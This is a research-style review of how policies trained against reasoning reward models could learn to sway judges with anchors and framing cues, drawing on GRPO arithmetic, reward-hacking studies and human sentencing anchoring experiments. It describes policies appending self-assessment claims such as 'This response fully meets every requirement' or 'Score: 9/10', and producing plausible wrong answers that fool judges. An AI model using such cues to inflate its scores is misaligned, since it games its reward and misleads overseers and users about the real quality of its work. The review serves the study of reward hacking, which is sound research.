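# Anchoring and Framing of Reasoning Reward Models by Optimized Policies

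## How a policy is trained against a reward model that reasons

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers shape a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt and receives a score, and an update to its weights then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can score arithmetic or code with unit tests. No such program exists for essays or medical advice, so another model, called the reward model, usually scores those.

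Many recent reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Developers hope this will make the scores more careful, and it at least makes them easier to inspect. But people can still be influenced by irrelevant information when they reason. Experienced lawyers and judges, for example, shift the sentences they give toward numbers they know are meaningless. If reward models have a similar weakness, a policy trained for high scores could learn to include such numbers, or something with the same effect, in its answers. Its scores would then rise without its answers improving.

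### The policy and its judge

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally describes the policy as assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. Training adjusts the policy's weights to maximize the expected total reward. If the reward model scores only complete answers, the reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score. The policy therefore gets one number for perhaps several hundred words, with no indication of which words raised or lowered it.

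A judge is a language model that scores answers, whether the scores are used for training or only for evaluation. The older kind outputs only a number. Developers generally build it by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a layer that has a single output, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. This kind of judge is fast, but its output doesn't show why one answer got 6.2 and another 5.8.

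A reasoning reward model writes an analysis, then ends with a verdict in a fixed format that software can extract. The name comes from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose judge compares two answers after sorting the question into one of two kinds. For a conversational question, the judge writes its own weighted criteria, justifies them and checks both answers against them. For a mathematics or code problem, it solves the problem itself before evaluating the answers. The best version averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better answer, compared with 78.8 for the best model in the comparison that outputs only a number.

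### How the judge learns to reason

Training a reasoning judge usually takes two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues started with pairs of answers labeled to show which was better, and asked a model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write reasoning that justified the label. The judge therefore learns from arguments written for a verdict that was already fixed. In the second stage, the judge writes its own reasoning and gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not.

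Judges that give a single score are trained similarly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models first learned to imitate its reasoning and grades, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the known grade and ŝ the judge's own. A grade that is off by three points still gets a reward of 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, reducing malformed ones from 5–10% to under 1%. Judges that skipped the imitation stage agreed somewhat less with gpt-oss-120b.

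Both recipes reward only the verdict, not the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same choice for a judge that works through lists of criteria. Only the fields that a program can check count toward the judge's reward, and its free-form reasoning is unsupervised. This training does not specifically teach a judge to discount what an answer says about itself, unless the training data happen to contain self-praising answers with low grades. If the stronger model that supplied the grades scored such answers too highly, the judge would learn to do the same.

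### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

Judges give verdicts in three formats. The simplest is a single score for a single answer. For policy training, Liu and colleagues replaced the printed grade with the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that splits its probability between 6 and 7 might then give a reward of 6.4. The average distinguishes more finely between answers, and it also means that a phrase can raise the reward without changing the printed grade.

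In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. To turn comparisons into rewards, Liu and colleagues compared every answer to a prompt with all the others and used each answer's win rate as its reward. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and training took roughly six times as long as with single scores. A comparison records only which answer won, so a phrase just strong enough to tip a close comparison earns the answer a full win.

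The third format is the rubric, a list of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score of answer y to prompt x on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Suppose accuracy has weight 5, completeness 3 and clarity 2, and the judge marks each as met or unmet. A sentence that gets the judge to mark completeness as met for an incomplete answer adds 3 of the 10 possible points. Rubrics make a judgment easier to audit, but they also give the policy more separate criteria it can try to exploit.

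### One step of GRPO

The most common training algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of G answers to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the judge score each one, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
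5. Adjust the weights so that tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens from answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The original algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Liu and colleagues used groups of 8.

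Suppose a group has eight identical answers, except that one ends with a self-assessment claim such as "This response fully meets every requirement." The judge gives the seven plain answers a 6 and the one with the claim a 7. The mean is 49/8 = 6.125. The squared deviations average 0.109, so the standard deviation is 0.331. Now suppose the claim had changed the judge's score by only a tenth of a point.

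| Score with the claim | Score of the other seven | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with the claim | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 6.1 | 6 | 6.0125 | 0.0331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

As long as the other scores tie, the size of the judge's error doesn't affect the advantages. A shift of size d puts the marked answer 7d/8 above the mean and makes the standard deviation d√7/8. Dividing the first by the second cancels d and gives the marked answer an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65.

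The eight answers are identical until seven stop and one goes on to add the claim. Over the shared text, the pushes nearly cancel, because the +2.65 from the longer answer is offset by −0.38 from each of the other seven. The update therefore acts mainly at the point where the answers diverge, making the claim more likely and stopping without it less likely.

This pressure depends on how common the claim already is. If four of the eight answers contain it, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight do, every advantage is zero and there is no pressure. The advantages are also zero when no answer contains the claim, so the policy has to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it. If one answer in a hundred contains the claim, about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one such answer.

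*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two answers in a group, the same division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) deals with recommendation lists scored by how many people named an item. An item named by one of 40 responders can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40, although the paper treats this as a worst case.

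An obvious remedy is to drop the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). In the example above, the marked answer would then get +0.875 for the full point and +0.0875 for the tenth of a point. The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that hard questions with only a few correct answers in the group also count for less, and the policy may learn the most from those questions.

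### What noise does to a small shift

Exact ties are rare in practice. Answers differ, and judges often sample their reasoning randomly, so the same text can get different scores. Suppose each score in the example carries independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point. A claim that adds a full point still gets a positive advantage in about 97% of groups. A claim that adds a tenth of a point does so in only about 57%, and its average advantage drops from 2.65 to roughly 0.18. Real differences in quality between the answers weaken the claim's effect in much the same way.

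So noise removes most, but not all, of the effect that tiny shifts have in the tied example. A lean of 57 to 43 points the same way in every batch, while random errors point in different directions and tend to cancel. Over enough training steps, this small advantage can still add up unless something else in training counteracts it.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the chance that GRPO gives an answer's advantage the correct sign. For an answer whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group mean, the chance is Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is the number of answers in the group, and SNR is the variance of the true quality gaps divided by the variance of the judge's error. With eight answers and equal variances, the chance is 86%.

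To measure the error, they also took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, made 55 variants of each that changed the presentation but kept the content, and had three judges score them all, with randomness turned off as far as the settings allowed. Gemini-3-Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, but its scores varied across the variants, with a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points. This variation is noise as a measure of quality, but it may be useful to a policy that controls its own wording, because training can reinforce any wording that reliably gains a point.

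Dividing by the standard deviation gives such errors more weight. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that when the scores in a group are close together and much of their spread is error, the division magnifies that error. With a reward model that outputs only a number, removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

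### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three terms:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the total effect of the judge's biases on that answer's score, and ε is random error. In the example of the eight answers, r_true is the same for all eight, ε is zero, and B is one point higher for the answer with the claim, so the whole gradient comes from B.

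They define reward hacking as what happens when the average training reward, B, rises during training while the average real quality, r_true, stays flat or falls. This can happen without the policy representing the judge or intending anything, because training reinforces any habit that happens to raise B.

B may become a bigger problem as training goes on. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from a finite set of answers, while the policy keeps moving toward text unlike any of them. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and even a small rewording may give it another unfamiliar input.

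The equation is hard to use because nobody observes r_true. One substitute is the score of a second, usually stronger judge that is not used in training. The training judge supplies the reward, and this reference judge checks the result. The check works only to the extent that the two judges have different biases, since a phrase that inflates both scores looks like real improvement. Wang and colleagues instead add a bias deliberately. Their training reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of known size whenever another judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The difference between the training reward and the ordinary judge's score then gives the exact contribution of the added bias, but the ordinary judge's own biases remain undetected in the "clean" score.

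### Selection without training

A policy's outputs can drift toward a judge's weaknesses even if nobody updates the policy. In best-of-N sampling, as Sriraman and Block (2026) define it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a fixed model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward, so the judge's filtering changes which answers users see.

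Suppose that 5% of a model's answers end with a self-assessment claim, that the claim slightly raises the score, and that the answers would otherwise score the same. The returned answer then includes the claim 56% of the time with N = 16 and 96% of the time with N = 64. As in the GRPO example with ties, the size of the bonus doesn't matter, because the highest-scoring answer is returned however small its lead.

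*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats N, the number of samples in best-of-N, as a measure of optimization strength. As N increases, true quality may keep rising, rise to a threshold and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Best-of-N takes little compute, so it is a convenient first test of whether a judge can be exploited. It cannot show what a policy would learn, because it only selects from outputs the model already sometimes produces, whereas training can make a rare behavior common and then build on it.

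### Anchors, framing cues and a test for them

An anchor is a value or verdict that a judge sees before judging and that pulls the judgment toward it, even though it carries no information about quality. For example, "Score: 9/10" at the end of an answer is an anchor if it raises the judge's grade toward 9. A framing cue is wording that changes how an answer or task is described without changing the answer's quality. For example, a policy could describe the same summary, which skips half of a document, as "partial" or "focused".

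A self-assessment claim can anchor the judge by giving it a verdict, and can frame the answer by describing it favorably. It might also work more simply, if the judge takes the claim as evidence.

A cue counts as a case of the problem only if it carries no information about quality, changes the score when the content stays fixed, and becomes more common under optimization.

A cue can carry information about an answer's quality. If a policy writes "I checked this result" mostly when it has checked and the result is correct, it makes sense for a judge to give the phrase some weight. Wang and colleagues test for this by comparing how often good and bad answers contain a cue, using an odds ratio for which 1 means no association. Early in one of their runs, the ratio for self-praise was 0.53, so answers with self-praise were less likely to be good, and a judge that rewarded it would have tended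 to favor worse answers. The ratio can also change during training, because a phrase that once accompanied careful work stops being informative when the policy adds it to every answer.

To test whether the cue changes the score, an experimenter takes an answer, adds or removes the cue, changes nothing else, and has the judge score both versions. If the judge samples its reasoning, it should preferably score each version several times.

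Testing the condition about optimization requires training a policy, or at least selecting among its answers, and counting how often the cue appears. Wang and colleagues track the share of high-scoring answers that contain the cue at each training step. The size of that share proves little by itself, because a cue that raises scores will be overrepresented among high scorers from the first step. Growth in the cue's frequency over time is a better sign of optimization, and is best measured over all of the policy's answers. An experiment in which researchers plant the cue themselves can show that a judge is susceptible, but not whether any policy would find that cue on its own.

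## What irrelevant numbers and wording did to judges passing sentence

In each experiment on legal professionals, a researcher chooses a number, shows it to someone who has just read a case file, and records the sentence they give. This shows how much a number can influence trained people who know it is meaningless. The results also support a theory that careful thought can carry an anchor's influence into the final judgment instead of removing it. If something similar happens in language models, a language model judge that reasons before scoring may be no more resistant to anchoring than one that doesn't.

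### Four experiments with irrelevant demands

At the end of a German trial, the prosecutor demands a specific sentence and the judge then decides. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether such a number affects the judge's decision even when it is irrelevant to the case.

Their first experiment gave human judges and prosecutors a rape case in which a journalist telephones to ask about the sentence. For half of the participants, the journalist asks whether it will be higher or lower than one year, and for the other half, higher or lower than three years. The experimenters told everyone not to answer. Bennett (2014) reports in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* that the average sentence was 25.43 months after the one-year question and 33.38 months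 after the three-year question. The difference between these averages is about a third of the difference between the journalist's two numbers. Judges and prosecutors responded alike.

A journalist has no say in a sentence, but participants might still take a journalist's question as a hint about what informed people expect. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the second experiment, which removed this hint. Practicing human judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. Half then saw a prosecutor's demand for three months on probation, and half saw a demand for nine months. Both groups read in the instructions that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, then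 gave their own sentence. Sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation and were higher after the demand for nine months.

Some participants may not have believed the instructions, so in the third experiment participants produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give three or nine, and wrote the result into their own questionnaires. Afterwards 79% said the demand was not relevant to their decision, but the sentences still followed the dice. Englich notes that participants answered this question after choosing a sentence, so some of the other 21% may have been reporting an influence they had noticed.

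By Englich's account, the participants with the dice in the third experiment were junior lawyers who had only just begun to work on criminal cases in court, though later accounts often call them judges. The evidence that a random number influences people with long experience comes mainly from the second experiment, where participants had only the experimenters' word that the number was random.

Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, gave another group of junior lawyers a similar shoplifting case and the same two demands, but presented each demand as an ordinary one from the prosecutor. The average sentence was about five months after the low demand and eight after the high one.

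The fourth experiment was designed to find the cause. It followed the dice procedure, but between rating the demand and passing sentence, participants sorted words on a computer screen as fast as they could. Each word stood for an argument in the shoplifting case, and they pressed one key if it was incriminating and another if it was exculpatory. Participants with the high demand recognized incriminating arguments much faster than those with the low demand. So the dice had changed which arguments came to mind most easily. The sorting task alone doesn't show that those arguments then raised the sentence, although the theory behind the experiment predicts that they would.

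*Playing dice* reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. Englich describes a related 2005 study that compared people experienced in criminal law with human judges without that experience. A prosecutor's demand influenced both groups about equally. The experienced group felt more certain of their sentences, but certainty did not correlate with resistance to the anchor. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, cite studies from outside criminal courts in which experience reduced anchoring without eliminating it, and Bennett describes a meta-analysis of negotiations that found a weaker, though still substantial, effect on experienced negotiators.

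### How careful thought could carry an anchor

Mussweiler and Strack call their theory selective accessibility. Suppose a judge has to say whether the right sentence for a rape is higher or lower than five years. According to the theory, she first treats five years as a hypothesis and tests it. People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for evidence that fits, so she recalls that the defendant used force and that the victim clearly refused. She may well decide that five years is too long. But the facts she has just recalled come to mind more easily than the mitigating ones, and she relies on what comes easily when she chooses her own sentence. Her sentence ends up closer to five years than it otherwise would have, even if she rejected that number and every fact she used was true.

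This sequence can occur even when someone is careful. Englich and Soder conclude that the more thoroughly someone searches, the more evidence they find that fits the anchor, and the stronger the effect should be. Expertise offers no obvious protection either, because an expert knows more facts and past cases that could support the number.

The older explanation of anchoring predicts the opposite, that a judge that reasons at length should do better than one that answers at once. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who spun higher numbers gave higher estimates. Their explanation, anchoring and insufficient adjustment, was that people start from the given number, move toward a plausible answer and stop too early. Later versions add that people stop at the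 near edge of the range they find acceptable. If so, more effort should move them further from the anchor.

Adjustment does not easily explain the shoplifting case. Nine months on probation is an acceptable sentence for a twelfth theft, so a participant who starts there has no reason to move. Englich cites work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggesting that adjustment contributes only when people supply an anchor themselves and know it is wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and work down. A more recent paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence of one-directional adjustment away from anchors.

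Englich also considers two other explanations. One is that people remember the number and it influences their next answer. But after people compare the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number, the number affects their estimates of its width less than their estimates of its height. A number that was merely remembered should affect both equally. The other explanation is that people treat the number as a hint from whoever supplied it. That probably happens in real life, where a price list does contain information about prices, but it can't explain why a number from dice has an effect.

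Englich and Soder tried to use mood to test the link between thoroughness and anchoring. Earlier research had found that sad people process information more thoroughly than happy people. The researchers had 163 participants read the shoplifting case, then spend about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event from their own lives. The participants then saw the prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months and chose a sentence. About half were junior lawyers, and the rest were students of subjects other than law. The table gives their average sentences in months.

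| Participants | Mood | After the 3-month demand | After the 9-month demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of other subjects | Sad | 3.07 | 6.19 | 3.12 |
| Students of other subjects | Happy | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.26 |
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.85 | 7.44 | 2.59 |
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.42 | 8.60 | 3.18 |

Among the students, the anchor affected only the sad ones, which selective accessibility predicts but which is hard to explain if anchoring comes from laziness. This is weak evidence, because each of the eight groups had only about twenty people and the test for the whole pattern barely passed the usual 5% threshold. The experiment also manipulated mood, so any difference in thoroughness is an inference. The lawyers, who are the closer comparison for a trained judge, followed the anchor in both moods. Englich and Soder explain that experts process familiar material efficiently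 whatever their mood. This fits the theory, but it means the study offers no direct evidence that extra thought makes anchoring worse in experts, and the safer conclusion is that training did not protect the lawyers.

### The same facts in other units, another order or other words

Since 2001, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie have run experiments on human judges at judicial training conferences. The judges read a short hypothetical case and give a number, and only one detail differs between groups.

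Some of the details were numbers that participants legally had to ignore. In one case, the plaintiff revealed during settlement talks that he would accept $175,000. Participants who learned this awarded less than those who didn't, and participants who learned of a $10 million demand awarded more, although the materials repeated the rule against using anything said in settlement talks. In another case, a worker who had suffered racial abuse mentioned a similar case on a "court TV show." The median award was $50,000 when the materials included the amount awarded on the show, $415,300, and $6,250 when they didn't.

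Rachlinski and colleagues concede that these numbers might have carried some information. An award mentioned on television, for example, could suggest that such cases are serious. They write that only the German dice study gave direct evidence about the effect of a plainly irrelevant number, and throwing dice is so strange that participants may not have taken the study seriously. They therefore looked for realistic changes for their 2015 article that gave participants no new information about the case.

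In one study, judges gave shorter sentences on average when asked to answer in months instead of years. At a conference in 2010, 135 human judges read about a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar after learning that the victim had slept with his fiancée. The man had pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. Half of the questionnaires asked how many years he should serve, and half asked how many months. The average sentence was 9.7 years when judges answered in years and 66.4 months, or 5.5 years, when they answered in months. A quarter of those answering in years gave 12.5 years or more, while only one of the 60 answering in months gave more than 12.5 years.

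This is a very pure framing cue, since every participant knew that a year is twelve months. Some places sentence minor crimes in months and serious ones in years, so the word "years" might have suggested a serious offense. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the shift was too broad to come from the few participants used to such a system, and no experienced human judge needs a hint that manslaughter is serious. They also don't expect courts that sentence in months to be more lenient in practice, since people presumably get used to the unit they work with.

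Another experiment changed only the order of two unrelated cases. Participants sentenced one defendant for a threat or minor assault and another for manslaughter. The minor offender received more time when the manslaughter case came first: 1.61 years against 1.15 in US military courts, 0.82 against 0.56 in Arizona, and 0.76 against 0.14 in the Netherlands. The manslaughter sentence fell from 8.52 to 6.65 years in the military group when the minor case came first, but order made no significant difference to it in the other two groups. A model judge that scores several answers in one pass is in a similar situation, because each score can become a reference point for the next.

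The third experiment concerned legal limits on damages. Canada caps awards for pain and suffering, and judges there know about the cap, even if they don't remember its exact value after each inflation adjustment. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 115 of these judges the case of a programmer with lasting headaches and numbness after a road accident. The researchers had expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000, far below the cap of more than $330,000. Half of the judges read a version that mentioned the cap and its current value. Their median award was $85,000, compared with $57,500 for the other half, although a cap can only lower an award.

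Nearly all of the increase came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the median rose from $45,000 to $100,000. When the text mentioned the cap without attributing the reminder to anyone, the median rose only from $55,000 to $60,000. This suggests that participants were partly inferring that a defendant who brings up the maximum may be afraid of having to pay it, which would make the remark evidence, however weak, as well as an anchor. Yet 65 newly elected human judges in New York, who learned of a $750,000 cap without any such hint, gave a median of $250,000, compared with $100,000 for those who did not learn of it.

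A number can affect judges' decisions even when it is only part of a name. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* reports an experiment in which human judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada set a fine for a nightclub that had broken noise rules. Only the club's name varied, and the judges fined "Club 11,866" much more on average than "Club 58."

Rachlinski and colleagues prefer to explain such results by what Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon call scale distortion, rather than by selective accessibility. Frederick and Mochon found that people who had just estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower weights for a giraffe, but didn't change their estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. After the raccoon, a given number of pounds seemed like more, though people didn't think of the giraffe as smaller. In the damages case, the plaintiff's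 headaches would seem no worse to someone who had just read about the cap, but $50,000 would look small next to $330,000.

If selective accessibility is right, the arguments in a written explanation should lean toward the anchor. If the scale has shifted, the arguments can be fair and the distortion enters only when the writer turns them into a number, so a reader checking the reasoning would find nothing wrong. The sorting task in the fourth German experiment supports the first theory, and the giraffe result supports the second. Both processes may well occur, in proportions that vary by task.

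### How far to trust these results

Anchoring has replicated better than most findings in social psychology. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite a large 2014 replication project that found an effect two to three times as large as in the original studies. But that project repeated general estimation tasks, so its results don't confirm every claim about courtrooms.

The courtroom studies differ considerably in how experienced their participants were. According to the revision site InThinking, the 2001 experiment by Englich and Mussweiler that started the German series used 19 young trial judges with an average of nine months' experience. The participants in the dice study and the "experts" in the mood study were junior lawyers. Rachlinski and colleagues tested larger groups of much more senior judges, typically with more than ten years on the bench, so the general finding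 doesn't depend on trainees. But the best evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from the German studies.

Imhoff and Nickolaus raise a more serious objection to the German design. Most of those studies made participants say whether the demand was too high or too low before they gave a sentence. Nobody has to do this in court, and a person who has just called nine months "too high" may choose a sentence partly to stay consistent with that answer. In an earlier experiment by Englich, a spectator shouted a demand into the courtroom, and the effect could disappear when participants did not have to evaluate it. That result could also support selective accessibility, the theory that testing the number causes the bias. If so, asking someone to assess a claim explicitly could be riskier than letting them pass over it.

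Imhoff and Nickolaus preregistered their predictions and made the task more like a real trial. They gave 475 advanced law students a manslaughter file with closing speeches from both sides, and didn't ask them to rate the demands. The prosecution wanted either 105 or 153 months and the defense either 27 or 75. Both demands influenced the sentences, regardless of which came first. The data fit best with some participants following the prosecution and others the defense, a split that the average sentence hides. They add that following a lawyer's demand can be rational, since the lawyer knows the case. So although the study is good evidence that such demands influence sentences, it is weaker evidence that this influence is a mistake.

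All of these cases are hypothetical. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were probably less motivated than they would be in court and may have looked for an easy cue. Data from real trials are hard to interpret because prosecutors ask for more when crimes are worse. One study gets around this problem by looking at human judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations from forms that officials had sometimes filled in incorrectly. The erroneous recommendations still influenced the sentences. However, a study of videotaped jury deliberations concluded that warnings about lawyers' demands as anchors had been overstated.

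Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis of legal experiments, in which Piotr Bystranowski, Bartosz Janik, Maciej Próchnicki and colleagues concluded that legal decisions are susceptible to salient numbers. The effects were somewhat weaker in criminal than in civil cases but followed a similar pattern. The meta-analysis also supports the finding that damage caps act as anchors. The pooled results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to one laboratory or one kind of case, but they can't show how much of it is a rational response to informative numbers.

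### What reduced the effect

Simple remedies for anchoring have worked poorly. Englich cites experiments in which neither a warning about anchoring nor a stronger motive to be accurate reduced it. Having to explain a decision reduced anchoring in some research, but when Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie asked human judges to explain their awards in the TV-show case, the irrelevant $415,300 still influenced the awards. This may be the closest human parallel to a reasoning reward model, which also has to write down its reasons. However, the result comes from a single case, and an explanation can always come after the number has influenced the decision.

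A prosecutor's sentencing demand can anchor even the defense lawyer who is supposed to argue against it. In the 2005 study, Englich and her colleagues showed defense lawyers a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in a rape case. The lawyers requested higher sentences after seeing the higher demand, though none of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then gave judges the lawyers' requests along with the original demand. The prosecutor's demand influenced the final sentences mostly through its effect on the defense's requests.

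Englich and Viola Rost gave participants either the three strongest or the three weakest defense arguments for the shoplifting case. The prosecutor's number affected the sentence, but the quality of the arguments did not, even though participants could tell which arguments were strong. People can apparently judge quality correctly without using that judgment when they choose a number.

Rachlinski and colleagues tried supplying better numbers. They asked 242 human judges in Ohio to compensate a teacher who had lost his right arm. Some read that the plaintiff had mentioned a television award of either $150,000 or $10 million, and half also read about three real awards, which ranged from $214,000 for a lost thumb to $11 million for quadriplegia with brain damage. The median awards, in thousands of dollars, were as follows.

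| | $150,000 anchor | No anchor | $10 million anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three real awards | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| With the three real awards | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The extra information appeared to remove the effect of the high anchor but not the low one. It also raised awards in general, presumably because the real cases acted as anchors themselves. Even the apparent success with the high anchor is uncertain, because a different statistical test found that the $10 million anchor had no significant effect to begin with. According to Palo Alto University, the meta-analysis found that an opposing number, or counteranchor, works to some extent but doesn't substantially weaken the main anchor.

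The most promising instruction follows from selective accessibility. If an anchor works by bringing to mind evidence that supports it, then looking for evidence against it should weaken its effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this "consider the opposite" strategy in 2000 with estimates of used-car prices. The anchor was a figure from someone who admitted to knowing little about cars, and listing reasons why it was wrong reduced its effect on the estimates. This instruction is more specific than telling people to think harder or be careful, because it specifies which evidence to look for. It also requires knowing which number is the anchor, which is easy when the experimenter planted it. Because the test used car prices, it doesn't show how well the instruction would work on someone passing sentence.

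Bennett, a federal trial judge, would rather change the order in which human judges see information before sentencing. US federal guidelines recommend a range for each sentence, and the report that a judge receives before sentencing usually presents this range early. Bennett proposes putting the defendant's history and circumstances first and having the judge write down a tentative sentence before seeing the range. If the two differ, the judge has to work out why. Bennett offers this as a practical reform and does not report testing it, but the logic is the same as that of commit-first judging, in which a language model writes its own answer before using the one it has to score.

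### Where the comparison with language models stops

The findings in humans suggest that a sentence such as "This response fully meets every requirement" could raise the score a reasoning reward model gives. When testing the claim, the model would pick out the passages that support it and so score the response higher. If this hypothesis is right, more reasoning would not reliably prevent the effect, but an instruction to look for unmet requirements might.

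None of these experiments tests that hypothesis, and it could fail for several reasons. Selective accessibility is a theory about human memory, in which recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall. A language model can use any part of the answer without having to recall it, although nothing guarantees that its reasoning will give each part equal weight. The human participants also chose a number of months or dollars from a wide range, so an anchor could shift how they used the scale. There is much less room for such a shift when a model judge marks a single criterion as met or unmet. Finally, most of the human anchors were numbers, while a self-assessment claim is usually a verdict in words, which a model judge may accept as true. Accepting a false claim can inflate a score just as anchoring can, so telling the two effects apart requires experiments on language models.

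## Three answers to the question

Existing research supports three answers to the question of whether a policy can learn to sway a reasoning judge with anchors and framing cues. On the anchoring view, reading an answer biases a judge toward it, more thinking doesn't remove the bias, and a policy will learn to exploit it during training. On the protection view, a judge that works through explicit criteria relies less on surface cues, so better reasoning makes it harder to fool. On the ordinary-error view, scores inflate because rubrics are incomplete and judges miss mistakes or follow instructions hidden in an answer, so terms like "anchoring" explain little. Most of the researchers cited here studied something narrower and don't defend any of these views as a whole.

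### The anchoring view

A judge usually has no correct answer to compare with the one it is scoring. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge can only assess whether an answer looks correct. Recognizing a plausible solution is often easier than verifying it, so the judge will accept some wrong answers. A policy gets the same reward for these as for correct ones, and when it can't solve a problem, a convincing wrong answer is the only way to get that reward.

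Zhou calls the cause anchoring because the same model accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to judge in a different order. It still accepted 72% of a trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the solution independently, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was scoring.

Selective accessibility, the theory behind the German sentencing experiments, would explain this pattern, though Zhou's argument doesn't depend on psychology. A judge model that reads "The total is 42" before recomputing the answer may look for an interpretation of the problem that leads to 42.

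Other work on language models points to the same conclusion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites experiments on numerical estimates in which neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor fully removed its effect. It also cites a study that traced anchoring to the early layers of the network. If so, an anchor could affect a judge's reasoning from the first word. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes research by Wu and Aji in which models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style.

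Replacing the judge may not help either. Zhou found that wrong answers produced under one judge also fooled larger judges, judges from other model families, and a panel of three that had to agree. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to plausibility, so a policy that makes its errors more plausible fools them all.

However, the wrong answers from Zhou's policies were cleanly structured solutions with faulty arithmetic, and Zhou distinguishes these from surface tricks. The policies did not learn to add irrelevant numbers or self-praise. The study therefore supports the claim that a shown answer can bias a judge, but it is an extrapolation to say that a policy would also discover an anchor such as "Score: 9/10".

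### The protection view

Surface cues should matter most when a judge has little other basis for deciding. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot gave a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other gave seven with explanations. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred the list because it was comprehensive and well organized. RM-R1, which had also learned from a stronger model's reasoning, first gave accuracy 40% of the weight. It then identified doubtful symptoms in the list, such as vision loss, and chose the other answer. Both judges wrote out their reasoning, so the difference here came from their choice of criteria.

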